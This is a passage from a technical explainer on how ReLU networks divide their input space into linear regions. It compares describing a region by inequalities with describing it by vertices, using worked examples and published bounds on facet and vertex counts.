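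The five-neuron network illustrates the step in two dimensions. Its hand-picked weights make some boundaries parallel, but the counting works the same way. Without neuron 5, the plane has 10 regions and 14 boundary segments. Neuron 5's boundary crosses the boundaries of neurons 1, 4 and 3 at one point each, which divides it into four pieces. Adding it gives 10 + 4 = 14 regions and 14 + 4 + 3 = 21 segments. The average is 2 × 21 / 14 = 3 facets per region, below the limit of 4. The region around (3, 1.5) has four facets, more than the average.

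Komei Fukuda and three co-authors had proved the same limit in 1991 for arrangements of flat hyperplanes, which covers networks with one hidden layer. Their proof doesn't work for bent boundaries. Gaines and Bi avoid this problem by using sign patterns instead of shapes. Every region, facet and smaller piece has a unique list of signs, which records whether each neuron's preactivation is positive, negative or zero, so they can count the pieces by counting the lists.

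Before that, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) had proved a limit of 4 for networks with two inputs and any number of layers, and a limit of about 3d − 2 for deep networks in which every bias is zero, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*. For one hidden layer, the limit falls to about 2d0 if the weight matrix has a lower rank d0, which means that the neurons respond to only d0 independent combinations of the inputs. They argue that regions become simpler as a network learns, citing evidence that training tends to produce low-rank weights.

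### When growth really is linear

Gaines and Bi also proved that every region has at least as many facets as there are inputs (d) or first-layer neurons, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, a single layer of four neurons with five inputs gave 16 regions, and each region needed all four inequalities. Pruning removes none of the inequalities in such a network, so the list grows by one per neuron.

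The claim of linear growth is therefore reasonable for a network that is small compared with its input. For a greyscale image with 784 pixels, the limit is 2d = 1,568, so the theorem does not guarantee a shorter list unless the network has more neurons than that. OpenBox's pruned lists for clothing photographs had two and four inequalities, far below this limit and even below the minimum of eight for its networks. This is probably because its training method set many weights to exactly zero, a case the theorem excludes.

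The average number of inequalities a region needs levels off once the number of neurons passes 2d. Adding neurons to the last layer, or in a new layer after it, always raises the average, but never above 2d. With a single hidden layer, the average converges to 2d as the layer widens. Gaines and Bi observed similar convergence in deeper networks but did not prove it.

The experiments used small networks trained to sort points from three clusters. Every region of each trained network was listed, and each design was repeated five times with new data. The table shows the results for networks with 16 neurons per layer.

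| Inputs | Hidden layers | Inequalities in the raw list | Regions | Average facets per region | Limit (2d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 137 | 3.74 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 2,128 | 3.94 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 9.02 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | about 269,000 | 9.61 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 48 | about 1.8 million | 9.78 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 64 | about 5 million | 9.80 | 10 |

With five inputs, going from one layer to four made the raw list four times as long, while the average pruned list grew by less than one inequality. The extra neurons mostly created more regions. The distribution of facet counts had a single peak just below 2d and a longer tail on the high side.

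The averages were less regular in narrower networks. With eight neurons per layer and five inputs, a region needed an average of 8.77 inequalities in the two-layer network and 8.25 in the four-layer one. This doesn't contradict the result that adding neurons raises the average, because Gaines and Bi trained each network separately rather than extending an existing one.

The theorem is about linear regions, but an explanation also needs the K − 1 decision inequalities. These add at most K − 1 facets and may make other inequalities redundant, as in the example. If the control policy with eight inputs and 128 neurons has four possible actions, the raw list has 131 inequalities and 1,179 numbers. Adding the three decision inequalities to an average linear region gives at most 19 inequalities and 171 numbers, which is far fewer, but 19 weighted sums of eight variables are still a lot to read.

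### Regions that contain data

The average gives every region the same weight, including the many that contain no real inputs. Someone who asks for an explanation has a real input, and the regions that contain real inputs tend to have more facets.

Gaines and Bi tested this by locating 10,000 training points in the regions of three networks. One network predicted California house prices from eight variables using a single layer of 128 neurons, and they analysed all of it. The other two classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). For these, they treated the early layers as a fixed feature extractor and analysed only the later layers, which had 5 inputs and 24 neurons for MNIST and 10 inputs and 128 neurons for CIFAR10. They found every region of the MNIST classifier. For the other two networks, they stopped the search at 8 million regions and then added any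 others that contained one of the 10,000 points.

In all three cases, the regions with training data tended to have more than 2d facets, where 2d was 16 for the house prices, 10 for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR10. In the MNIST classifier, the data gradually moved into regions with more neighbours during training. Gaines and Bi do not have a full explanation for this. The house-price result is the most relevant to explaining decisions because its inequalities are about the original variables, while those from the other two networks are about hidden features that a reader would still have to interpret.

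Fan and colleagues saw a similar shift in a network with five inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, which predicted whether a COVID-19 patient was at high risk. During training, regions with 10 to 13 facets became more common and regions with fewer than eight became rarer. After training, no region they found had more than 22 of the 40 possible facets.

They also examined a much larger network, a modified LeNet-5 image classifier trained on MNIST, whose raw list had 26,796 inequalities. Solving a linear program for each one would have taken too long, so they estimated the number of facets with a random method called hit-and-run, which sends out lines from an input in random directions and records the first boundary each line hits. They stopped after 1,000 attempts in a row found no new facets, which took about 120,000 attempts per region. For 200 images of random noise, the method found an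 average of 1,677 facets per region.

This is about 6% of the raw list, so pruning shortens it greatly. However, 1,677 is still slightly more than 2d (1,568 for these images), and it is probably an undercount because random lines can miss small facets. Gaines and Bi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers fully connected networks and LeNet-5 has convolutional layers. The 200 images also don't represent all regions equally, since a random input is more likely to land in a large region than in a small one.

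### Regions with a facet for every neuron

A single region can need every inequality in the raw list. Fan and colleagues show how to build such a region in two dimensions. The first-layer neurons form the sides of a polygon, and each second-layer neuron cuts off one of its corners, which adds a side. Choosing the second-layer weights only requires solving a small system of linear equations. The same method works with more inputs and layers, and it produces a region with as many facets as the network has neurons.

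Such regions are rare when a single layer has many more neurons than inputs. In *Rich Cells in an Arrangement of Hyperplanes*, Bárány, Bunting and colleagues (1995) studied cells that have a piece of every hyperplane on their boundary. Five or more lines in a plane can have at most one such cell. In three dimensions, 100 planes in general position create 166,751 cells, and Bárány and colleagues proved that at most 108 of them can border all 100 planes. A construction in *Cells with many facets in arrangements of hyperplanes* gives at least 101 such cells, so the limit is nearly exact.

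The average limits how common large lists can be. In the control policy with eight inputs and 128 neurons, every region has at least eight facets if the weights are typical, and the average is at most 16, so at most a third of the regions can have 32 or more facets. The data could still be concentrated in those regions, so anyone planning to use these explanations should count the facets for a sample of real inputs.

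Fan and colleagues also describe a network in which the average number of inequalities a region needs, and not just the maximum, approaches the number of first-layer neurons. The boundaries of the first layer all pass through one point and form a many-sided cone, which the second-layer neurons slice repeatedly. This need not conflict with the limit of 2d, because it works only as some of the weights grow towards infinity. At finite weights, each slice extends a little way beyond the cone and creates extra regions, which also count towards the average. Gaines and Bi also exclude cones with more than d sides meeting at a point.

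### What the pruned list still shows about earlier layers

Woods and colleagues see the main strength of the H-representation as showing how the earlier layers led to the region. This requires an inequality for every neuron, and pruning removes most of them. For the control policy with 128 neurons, the pruned list for an average region involves at most 16 neurons, so at least 112 are missing.

Pruning selects neurons by the position of their boundaries, so it may drop some that are central to the decision. In the five-neuron network, the pruned explanation of decision A keeps neurons 2 and 4 and drops neurons 1, 3 and 5. Neuron 3 is off and affects neither score. However, neuron 1 is the only neuron that contributes to the winning score, which is A = 2h1 + 1.5 in this region, and neuron 5 adds h5 to the losing score. Neuron 4 is also off and affects neither score, but it is kept because its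 boundary forms one side of the region.

The coefficients partly reflect the earlier layers. Neuron 4's inequality is x1 + x2 ≤ 5 only because neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. But a first-layer neuron with weights (1, 1) and bias −5 would give the same inequality, so a reader can't infer the earlier neurons' states from the coefficients.

The pruned list is more informative about what happens at the edge of the region, provided each inequality is labelled with its neuron. If x1 + x2 rises above 5, neuron 4 switches on and the formula for A changes from 2x1 − 0.5 to 3x1 + x2 − 5.5. To show which neurons were active at the input, an explanation would also need the activation pattern. The pattern takes only one bit per neuron, but it grows linearly with the network.

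## Describing a region by its vertices

The linear region around (3, 1.5) is a four-sided figure with corners, or vertices, at (1, 1), (4, 1), (1.5, 3.5) and (1, 3). The vertices determine the region as completely as its inequalities do. The decision inequality cuts this region down to the decision region for A, a triangle with vertices (1.5, 1), (4, 1) and (2.75, 2.25). With two inputs, each vertex is a point where two sides meet. For example, (2.75, 2.25) is where neuron 4's boundary, x1 + x2 = 5, meets the line where the scores tie, x1 − x2 = 0.5.

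### Weighted averages of vertices

A V-representation describes a bounded polytope as a list of vertices p1, …, pv. The polytope consists of every weighted average

x = w1p1 + w2p2 + … + wvpv,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The input (3, 1.5), for instance, equals 0.2 × (1.5, 1) + 0.4 × (4, 1) + 0.4 × (2.75, 2.25). Each point of a triangle has only one set of weights. In a polytope with more than d + 1 vertices, many points have several, although d + 1 vertices are always enough to produce any single point.

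The Minkowski–Weyl theorem for the bounded case, as Kaibel and Pfetsch state it in *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, says that every polytope can be described both by finitely many inequalities and by finitely many points. They add that if the numbers in one description are rational, the numbers in the other can be too. A computer stores a network's weights as rational numbers, so in principle it can convert a region from one form to the other without rounding.

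According to Fukuda's *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation* (2022), each form also has a unique shortest version whenever the polytope has at least one vertex and isn't flat. The inequalities are unique except that each can be multiplied by a positive number. Two correct programs must therefore find the same vertices for the same region.

### Extreme inputs and extreme scores

Each vertex is a complete input that a person could feed to the network, with every variable in its own units.

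The vertices also give each score's exact maximum and minimum over the region. A score is affine within the region, so its value at a weighted average of vertices is the same weighted average of its values at those vertices. An average lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it, so both extremes occur at vertices. The same is true of A's lead over B, which is also affine.

| Vertex | Vertex of | Score A | Score B | A's lead |
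|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | linear region | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| (1, 3) | linear region | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| (1.5, 3.5) | linear region | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| (4, 1) | both regions | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (1.5, 1) | decision region | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (2.75, 2.25) | decision region | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A's lead ranges from −2.5 to 2.5 across the linear region and from 0 to 2.5 within the decision region. At (3, 1.5) the lead is 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 1, which matches the margin in the list of inequalities. With two classes, the softmax probability of A rises with its lead, so it is highest at (4, 1), where it is about 92%.

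With more than two classes, the winning class's lead over each rival still has its minimum and maximum at vertices. Its lead over the closest rival is the smallest of several affine functions, so it also has its minimum at a vertex, but its maximum may lie inside the region.

### Regions that never end

The region just below the one around (3, 1.5), across the line x2 = 1, has the pattern 10001, with neuron 2 off. Its pruned inequalities are x1 ≥ 1, x1 ≤ 4 and x2 ≤ 1. They describe a strip that extends downward forever from its two vertices, (1, 1) and (4, 1). Weighted averages of these vertices produce only the line segment between them, so the V-representation also needs the ray (0, −1), a direction in which one can travel forever without leaving the region.

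The full Minkowski–Weyl theorem covers unbounded polytopes, which many authors call polyhedra. In Fukuda's statement, every polytope consists of the weighted averages of finitely many points, plus any non-negative multiples of finitely many rays. For example, the input (2, −3) equals 2/3 × (1, 1) + 1/3 × (4, 1) + 4 × (0, −1). The cddlib software prints a V-representation with one row per vertex or ray, starting with 1 for a vertex and 0 for a ray. It would list the strip as "1 1 1", "1 4 1" and "0 0 −1".

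A score may have no maximum on an unbounded region. In the strip, A's lead is x1 − 1.5, which doesn't change along the ray, so its minimum and maximum, −0.5 and 2.5, are still at the vertices. In the region to the right of the strip, neuron 4 is also on, and the region has vertices (4, 1) and (5, 1) and rays (0, −1) and (1, −1). A's lead there is 2x1 − 5.5, which grows by 2 with every step along (1, −1), so it has no maximum. On a region with at least one vertex, an affine function has a maximum only if it doesn't increase along any ray.

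Some regions have no vertices. *HV-symmetric polyhedra and bipolarity* (2024) calls a polytope "pointed" if it has at least one vertex, and only pointed polytopes have a V-representation made up of vertices and extreme rays. The three bands of the exclusive-or network are not pointed, because their boundaries are parallel lines. A region without vertices contains whole lines. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) explains that such a region is the sum of a pointed polytope and a vector space, which for these bands is the direction of the lines. If a network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs, none of its regions have vertices, because at least d boundaries must meet to form a vertex in a d-dimensional input space.

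Some software does not accept unbounded regions. *Implementation of Polyhedral Operations in CORA 2024* (Wetzlinger, Kotsev and colleagues, 2024) reports that CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for computing with sets, returns an error when a user requests the vertices of one. To check whether a region is bounded, CORA maximises each input in turn and then the negative of the sum of the inputs, which takes d + 1 linear programs. In the strip, x1 is at most 4 and x2 is at most 1, but −x1 − x2 has no maximum, so the strip is unbounded.

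Limiting the inputs to a chosen range solves the problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, restrict a network to a "domain of interest" because its formulas also apply to inputs that can't occur. In their example, a network that predicts cancer from a person's age and the share of their immediate family who died of cancer would accept an age of 1,000 and a share of 110%. If both inputs of the five-neuron network range from 0 to 10, the strip becomes a rectangle with vertices (1, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 1). The first two depend on the chosen range, and an explanation should label them so that readers don't mistake them for properties of the network.

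### Input ranges are a weaker description

Woods and colleagues write that the V-representation "provides the minimum/maximum values for the input in each dimension", and for this reason they consider it arguably more interpretable than the H-representation. They propose giving one set of ranges for the linear region and another for the decision region. The vertices determine these ranges, but the ranges alone describe only the bounding box, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the polytope.

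For the decision region, the ranges are 1.5 to 4 for x1 and 1 to 2.25 for x2. The box has an area of 3.125, twice the triangle's 1.5625. The excess consists of two smaller triangles of equal size:

- The upper left one contains (1.5, 2.25), where A scores 2.5 and B scores 3.75. The network chooses B there and everywhere else inside this triangle, which makes up a quarter of the box.
- The upper right one lies beyond neuron 4's boundary. The network still chooses A, but the region's formulas no longer hold. At (4, 2.25), A's score is 9, while the formula 2x1 − 0.5 gives 7.5.

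The explanation "A, because x1 is between 1.5 and 4 and x2 is between 1 and 2.25" is therefore wrong for a quarter of the inputs it covers. The linear region's ranges, 1 to 4 for x1 and 1 to 3.5 for x2, don't correct the error, because they also include (1.5, 2.25).

A bounding box matches a region exactly only when every side of the region is parallel to an axis, as in the strip after the input range cuts it off. As the number of inputs grows, a region can fill far less of its box. For example, the region where no input is negative and the inputs add up to at most 1 fills 1/d! of its bounding box when there are d inputs, which is half for two inputs and 1/40,320 for eight.

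The ranges can still rule inputs out, since an input outside them is certainly outside the region. To guarantee a decision, one needs a box entirely inside the region. The largest such box in the triangle runs from 2.125 to 3.375 in x1 and from 1 to 1.625 in x2. The network chooses A everywhere in this box, which contains (3, 1.5) but covers only half of the triangle. Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi, in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, fill a polytope with many inner boxes and cover it with many outer ones, which improves the fit but makes the list of boxes longer.

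Minimising and maximising each input subject to the inequalities gives the bounding box without finding any vertices. This takes two linear programs per input, so the triangle needs four. Wetzlinger and colleagues tested random bounded polytopes with roughly 2.5 to 3 inequalities per dimension. In 50 dimensions, one such program took 0.005 seconds on average, which implies about half a second for the whole box. Finding all the vertices took more than ten seconds in only 20 dimensions.

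Since a box takes little computation, CORA's developers suggest using it to speed up pruning. An inequality that holds strictly throughout the box is redundant, and this only needs to be checked at the corner where the inequality comes closest to failing. In the example, the box shows that the inequalities of neurons 1 and 5 are redundant for the decision region. Neuron 3's inequality, x1 + x2 ≤ 6, still needs a linear program because the corner (4, 2.25) violates it.

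Woods and colleagues also praise the V-representation for its brevity. A box takes only 2d numbers however large the network is, but a complete list of vertices can be far longer. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that inequalities are usually a more compact exact description of a bounded polytope than vertices.

### Which questions each form answers easily

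Tiwary (2008) points out in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes* that many operations that are easy in one form are hard in the other. The table compares the two forms for a bounded region. "NP-hard" means that no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Question | From inequalities | From vertices |
|---|---|---|
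| Does the region contain a given input? | Check each inequality | Solve a linear program |
| What is the largest value of a score? | Solve a linear program | Compute the score at each vertex |
| What is the bounding box? | Solve 2d linear programs | Find the smallest and largest coordinates |
| What is the intersection with another polytope in the same form? | Join the two lists | NP-hard |
| What is the image under a linear map? | Easy if the map has an inverse, otherwise NP-hard | Apply the map to each vertex |

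**Membership.** One violated inequality is enough to exclude an input. The point (1.5, 2.25), for example, violates x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5. With only the triangle's vertices, one has to look for weights on the vertices that produce the point. The only such weights that add up to 1 are 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and one is negative, so the point is outside. With more vertices, many sets of weights that add up to 1 can produce the point, and finding one with no negative weights means solving a linear program with one unknown per vertex. Fukuda advises against converting the vertices to inequalities just to test membership, because the conversion usually takes much more computation.

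**Intersection.** Suppose a user wants to add the condition that x2 is at most 1.5. This adds one inequality to the list of inequalities, but the list of vertices requires calculating two new points, (2, 1.5) and (3.5, 1.5), to replace (2.75, 2.25). Tiwary proved that computing the vertices of the intersection of two polytopes is NP-hard when both are given by their vertices. CORA converts both polytopes to inequalities, combines the lists and converts the result back to vertices. Because the decision region is itself an intersection, it makes sense to add the decision inequalities and any input range first and compute the vertices last.

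**Linear maps.** A region's formulas map its inputs to scores, so the region's image is the set of all scores the network can produce there. For the triangle, the image has the vertices (2.5, 2.5), (7.5, 5) and (5, 5), with A's score first. With inequalities, the image is easy to calculate if the map has an inverse, as it does here. The map of a control policy with eight inputs and four actions has no inverse, because it has fewer outputs than inputs. The calculation then involves a projection, which is like finding the shadow of a solid object. *On Computing the Shadows and Slices of Polytopes* (2008) proves that computing either the facets or the vertices of such a shadow from inequalities is NP-hard, which is a worst-case result. In the tests by Wetzlinger and colleagues, CORA took an average of about one second to apply a map without an inverse in 50 dimensions.

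Vertices are also convenient for checking a rule against a whole region. If a safety rule forbids A when x1 is below 1.2, the whole triangle complies, because the smallest x1 among its three vertices is 1.5. More generally, checking that a polytope given by vertices lies inside one given by inequalities only requires substituting each vertex into each inequality. The reverse problem, with the inner polytope given by inequalities and the outer one by vertices, is coNP-complete according to Kaibel and Pfetsch, so it too has no fast general method unless P = NP.

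### Which neuron made which side

A list of vertices doesn't show where each side comes from. A reader can tell from (1.5, 1) and (4, 1) that one side lies on x2 = 1, but not that this is neuron 2's boundary. The coordinates also don't distinguish the side where the decision changes from the sides where only the formulas change. But the scores show that A's lead is zero at both (1.5, 1) and (2.75, 2.25), so the side between them is the decision boundary.

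Substituting each vertex into the original inequalities recovers the missing labels. An inequality that holds with exact equality at a vertex comes from a boundary that passes through it:

- (1.5, 1) lies on neuron 2's boundary and the decision boundary.
- (4, 1) lies on the boundaries of neurons 2 and 4.
- (2.75, 2.25) lies on neuron 4's boundary and the decision boundary.

Kaibel and Pfetsch use the term "vertex-facet incidences" for the complete record of which vertices lie on which facets, and cddlib can save a similar record to a file. The labels come from the inequalities, so a program that shows them must also keep the H-representation.

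With these labels, the vertices identify neurons 2 and 4, as the pruned inequalities do, so the vertices reveal roughly as much about the earlier layers' role.

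## How many vertices a region has

A network's linear regions have at most 2^d vertices on average, where d is the number of inputs. Adding neurons doesn't raise this limit. However, a single region can have far more vertices, and the largest possible number grows with the size of the network.

Woods and colleagues write that the V-representation "has a constant size" however large the network is, and that it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This describes the average region well, but it is not true of every region. They base the claim on the d-dimensional cube, whose 2^d vertices they take to be the upper bound for any d-dimensional polytope.

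### Each vertex belongs to 2^d regions

In the five-neuron network, the neurons' boundaries meet in pairs at eight points: (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, 4), (1, 5), (1.5, 3.5), (2, 4), (4, 1) and (5, 1). For example, the boundaries of neurons 2 and 4 meet at (4, 1). Close to this point, neurons 2 and 4 can each be on or off, while neurons 1 and 5 stay on and neuron 3 stays off. The point is therefore a vertex of four regions, with the patterns 11001, 10001, 11011 and 10011.

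Each of the eight points is a vertex of four regions, so the vertex counts of the 14 regions add up to 32, an average of about 2.3 per region. The region around (3, 1.5) has four, which is above average.

Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, proved the general version for almost all weights. At every vertex, exactly d neurons have a preactivation of zero, and all 2^d combinations of on and off for these neurons occur around it. If a network has V vertices and R regions in total, the average number of vertices per region is therefore

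2^d × V / R.

The average is at most 2^d if the network has no more vertices than regions.

### Why vertices never outnumber regions

This follows from two known results about the faces of regions. A three-dimensional region has flat sides, edges and vertices, which are faces of dimension 2, 1 and 0. In d dimensions, the faces range in dimension from 0 to d − 1, and the region itself counts as a face of dimension d.

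The first result generalises the limit of 2d facets per region. Gaines and Bi proved that the k-dimensional faces in a network have at most 2k facets on average. A k-dimensional face lies where d − k boundaries meet. The remaining boundaries divide this k-dimensional intersection in the same way that they divide the input space, so the same limit applies with k in place of d.

The second result, from *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023), is that every k-dimensional face borders exactly 2(d − k) faces of dimension k + 1. This is because d − k neurons have a preactivation of zero on the face, and turning any one of them on or off leads to a different neighbour.

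With three inputs, the two results give three inequalities. Let E be the number of edges and F the number of flat sides in the whole network.

- Each vertex is an end of six edges, and an edge has at most two ends. So 6V ≤ 2E, or V ≤ E/3.
- Each edge borders four flat sides, and a flat side has at most four edges on average. So 4E ≤ 4F, or E ≤ F.
- Each flat side borders two regions, and a region has at most six flat sides on average. So 2F ≤ 6R, or F ≤ 3R.

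Together they give V ≤ E/3 ≤ F/3 ≤ R.

The same steps work for any number of inputs. If N_k is the number of k-dimensional faces, counting the pairs of neighbouring faces in two ways gives

2(d − k + 1) N_(k−1) ≤ 2k N_k.

Chaining these inequalities from k = 1 to k = d multiplies the left side by d × (d − 1) × … × 1 and the right side by 1 × 2 × … × d. Both products equal d!, so they cancel and leave N_0 ≤ N_d, or V ≤ R. The average region therefore has at most 2^d vertices, regardless of the network's width and depth.

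### How close networks come to the limit

For a network with one hidden layer, the exact average is easy to calculate. The boundaries are flat, and with typical weights any d of them meet at exactly one point, so the number of vertices is the number of ways to choose d of the n neurons. The number of regions is the number of ways to choose at most d neurons, according to a 1943 formula by R. C. Buck that Gaines and Bi use.

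With 16 neurons and four inputs, there are 1,820 vertices and 2,517 regions, so the average number of vertices per region is 16 × 1,820 / 2,517, or about 11.6. The table gives the average for other numbers of inputs.

| Inputs (d) | Vertices | Regions | Average vertices per region | Limit (2^d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 137 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 2,517 | 11.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 4,368 | 6,885 | 20.3 | 32 |
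| 8 | 12,870 | 39,203 | 84.0 | 256 |
| 11 | 4,368 | 63,019 | 142.0 | 2,048 |
| 14 | 120 | 65,519 | 30.0 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 1.0 | 65,536 |

The average number of vertices per region peaks at 11 inputs and then falls, because 16 neurons are too few to give most regions many vertices. With 16 inputs, all the boundaries meet at a single point, and every region is a cone with one vertex and 16 rays. The average can therefore keep growing exponentially with the number of inputs only if the network has many more neurons than inputs.

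The house-price network, with eight inputs and one layer of 128 neurons, meets this condition. By the same formulas, it has about 1.43 trillion vertices and 1.53 trillion regions, with an average of 239 vertices per region. For a single layer, this average approaches 2^d, here 256, as the layer widens.

There is no such formula for deeper networks, but for networks with two inputs, the facet counts that Gaines and Bi published are enough to calculate the average. A bounded polygon has as many vertices as sides and an unbounded one has one fewer, so the average number of vertices is the average number of sides minus the share of regions that are unbounded. For their trained networks with 16 neurons per layer, the average is about 3.51 vertices with one layer, 3.75 with two, 3.83 with three and 3.88 with four. Going from 16 to 64 neurons per layer added less than half a vertex to the average,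 so "constant size" is a fair description here.

### Input ranges and decisions

The limit of 2^d applies when the inputs can take any value. Restricting the inputs to a range can raise the average above 2^d. Suppose three inputs each range from 0 to 1, and the network has a single neuron with the boundary x1 + x2 + x3 = 1.5. The boundary cuts the cube into two equal pieces. Each piece keeps four of the cube's corners and gains six vertices where the boundary crosses the cube's edges, so each has ten vertices, more than the limit of 2^3 = 8.

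The range also adds vertices, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. To reduce their number, Berzins suggests using a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, which has only d + 1 corners. However, a simplex can't represent a separate range for each input, so it suits computation better than explanation.

In a network with two classes, the average number of vertices per decision region is still at most 2^d. The decision boundary is where the difference between the two scores is zero. An extra neuron in a further layer could compute that difference, so the theorem covers this boundary too. With more classes, the boundaries between pairs of classes depend on one another. If classes A and B have equal scores, and so do B and C, then A and C must also have equal scores, so the assumption of typical weights fails.

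Even with two classes, splitting a linear region by decision can give each part more vertices than the whole region had. Suppose a linear region with five inputs is a cube, and the decision boundary passes through its centre at an equal angle to all five axes. The cube has 32 vertices, and each half has 46: 16 original corners and 30 new points. The number of inequalities grows only from 10 for the cube to 11 for each half.

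### The most vertices a region can have

With two inputs, a region can have more than 2^2 = 4 vertices. For example, six first-layer neurons can create a hexagonal region if each one's boundary runs along one side. In the same way, n neurons can create a region with n sides and n vertices, so the number of vertices has no fixed maximum even with two inputs. More generally, any bounded polytope with m facets is a linear region of some network with m hidden neurons, because each neuron can take its weights and bias from one facet's inequality.

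The maximum for a given number of facets comes from the upper bound theorem, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970. Fukuda and Szedlák (2017), in *On the Complexity of Polytopes in LI(2)*, give the formula. A bounded d-dimensional polytope with m facets has at most

C(m − ⌈d/2⌉, m − d) + C(m − ⌊d/2⌋ − 1, m − d)

vertices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding up and down. For every m, some polytope reaches this maximum.

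With four inputs, the formula simplifies to m(m − 3)/2, so a region with 20 facets can have up to 170 vertices, more than ten times 2^4 = 16.

This case has a short proof. We can consider only simple polytopes, in which exactly d facets meet at every vertex, because slightly shifting the facets of any other polytope makes it simple without reducing the number of vertices.

1. In a simple four-dimensional polytope, four edges meet at every vertex. Each edge has two ends, so there are twice as many edges as vertices.
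2. Euler's formula in four dimensions states that vertices − edges + two-dimensional faces − facets = 0. Replacing the edges with twice the vertices gives vertices = two-dimensional faces − facets.
3. Each two-dimensional face is where two facets meet, and two facets share at most one such face. With 20 facets there are 190 pairs, so there are at most 190 two-dimensional faces.
4. The number of vertices is therefore at most 190 − 20 = 170.

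A region reaches the maximum when every pair of its facets meets.

Kaibel and Pfetsch note that, for a fixed number of inputs d, the maximum number of vertices grows roughly in proportion to m^⌊d/2⌋, where m is the number of facets. With four inputs, a region with 20 facets has at most 170 vertices, and one with 40 facets has at most 740. *Maximal admissible faces and asymptotic bounds for the normal surface solution space* (2010) shows that every additional facet raises the maximum. A larger network can create regions with more facets, so the worst-case size of the V-representation is not constant.

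A cube in d dimensions has 2^d vertices, but other polytopes with the same dimension and number of facets can have more. With four inputs and eight facets, a cube has 16 vertices and the maximum is 20. With eight inputs and 16 facets, a cube has 256 vertices and the maximum is 660.

With few facets, however, the maximum can be well below 2^d. For example, a six-dimensional polytope with nine facets can have at most 30 vertices, compared with 2^6 = 64 (Pfeifle and Ziegler, 2003, *On the Monotone Upper Bound Problem*). For a fixed number of facets, adding inputs can even reduce the maximum. A bounded region with 100 facets in 99 dimensions must be a simplex, so it has exactly 100 vertices.

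### Short inequalities can still produce many vertices

The sparse weights that Woods and colleagues suggest could make the inequalities easier to read, but they wouldn't necessarily shorten the list of vertices.

Fukuda and Szedlák studied polytopes whose inequalities each involve at most two variables. They describe a construction that groups the variables into pairs and assigns a polygon to each pair. Each vertex of the polytope combines one vertex from each polygon, so the polytope's vertex count is the product of the polygons' vertex counts.

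With four inputs and 20 neurons, for example, ten neurons could bound a decagon in x1 and x2, and the other ten a decagon in x3 and x4. The region inside both has 20 facets and 10 × 10 = 100 vertices. With eight inputs and 32 neurons, four octagons give 8^4 = 4,096 vertices. A reader could draw the four octagons on one page, but a list of the vertices would contain 32,768 numbers, eight for each vertex.

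Fukuda and Szedlák proved that this construction comes within a constant factor of McMullen's maximum when the number of inputs is fixed. The factor depends on the number of inputs but not on the number of inequalities.

### The fewest vertices a region can have

Barnette's lower bound theorem gives the minimum. Pineda-Villavicencio and Yost (2021), in *A lower bound theorem for d-polytopes with 2d+1 vertices*, state it for simple polytopes: with m facets in d dimensions, there are at least

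(d − 1)m − (d + 1)(d − 2)

vertices. With typical weights, every bounded region is simple, so the theorem applies.

Some polytopes reach this minimum, such as a simplex with corners cut off. A simplex has d + 1 facets and d + 1 vertices, which matches the formula. Cutting off a corner adds one facet, removes one vertex and creates d new ones, so the number of vertices and the formula's value both rise by d − 1.

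The theorem implies that a bounded region never has fewer vertices than facets. Subtracting m from the formula leaves (d − 2)(m − d − 1), which can't be negative because a bounded polytope has at least d + 1 facets. An octahedron has eight facets and only six vertices, but four facets meet at each vertex, which typical weights rule out in three dimensions.

With two or three inputs, the minimum and maximum are equal, so the number of facets determines the number of vertices. With m facets, a polygon has m vertices and a simple three-dimensional polytope has 2m − 4. From four inputs upwards, the gap between the two bounds widens quickly. The table shows both bounds for eight inputs.

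| Facets | Fewest vertices | Most vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 | 660 |
| 32 | 170 | 23,400 |
| 128 | 842 | 9,683,872 |

The last row describes a region that needs an inequality from each of the 128 hidden neurons in the control policy. Such regions can't be common. Regions have at most 256 vertices on average, so at most one in ten can have 2,560 or more.

Regions that contain real inputs tend to have more facets than average. In a bounded region, more facets raise both the minimum and the maximum possible number of vertices, but Gaines and Bi did not report vertex counts.

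Unbounded regions can have fewer vertices than facets. A cone with d facets has only one vertex, but its V-representation also needs d rays. Barnette's theorem can be adapted to an unbounded region by cutting the region off far from all its vertices. The cut adds one facet, and one new vertex on each unbounded edge. The number of vertices plus the number of unbounded edges is therefore at least the formula's value for m + 1 facets. The V-representation needs one ray for each unbounded edge, except that parallel edges share a ray.

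Unbounded regions are common in small networks. In Gaines and Bi's experiments with five inputs and 16 neurons per layer, 56% of regions were unbounded in networks with one layer and 16% in networks with four. Regions containing training data were unbounded more often than regions in general in their two image classifiers, but less often in their house-price network. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier uses most of its regions to draw the boundaries between classes, which leaves more of the data in the outer regions.

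### Comparing the two lists

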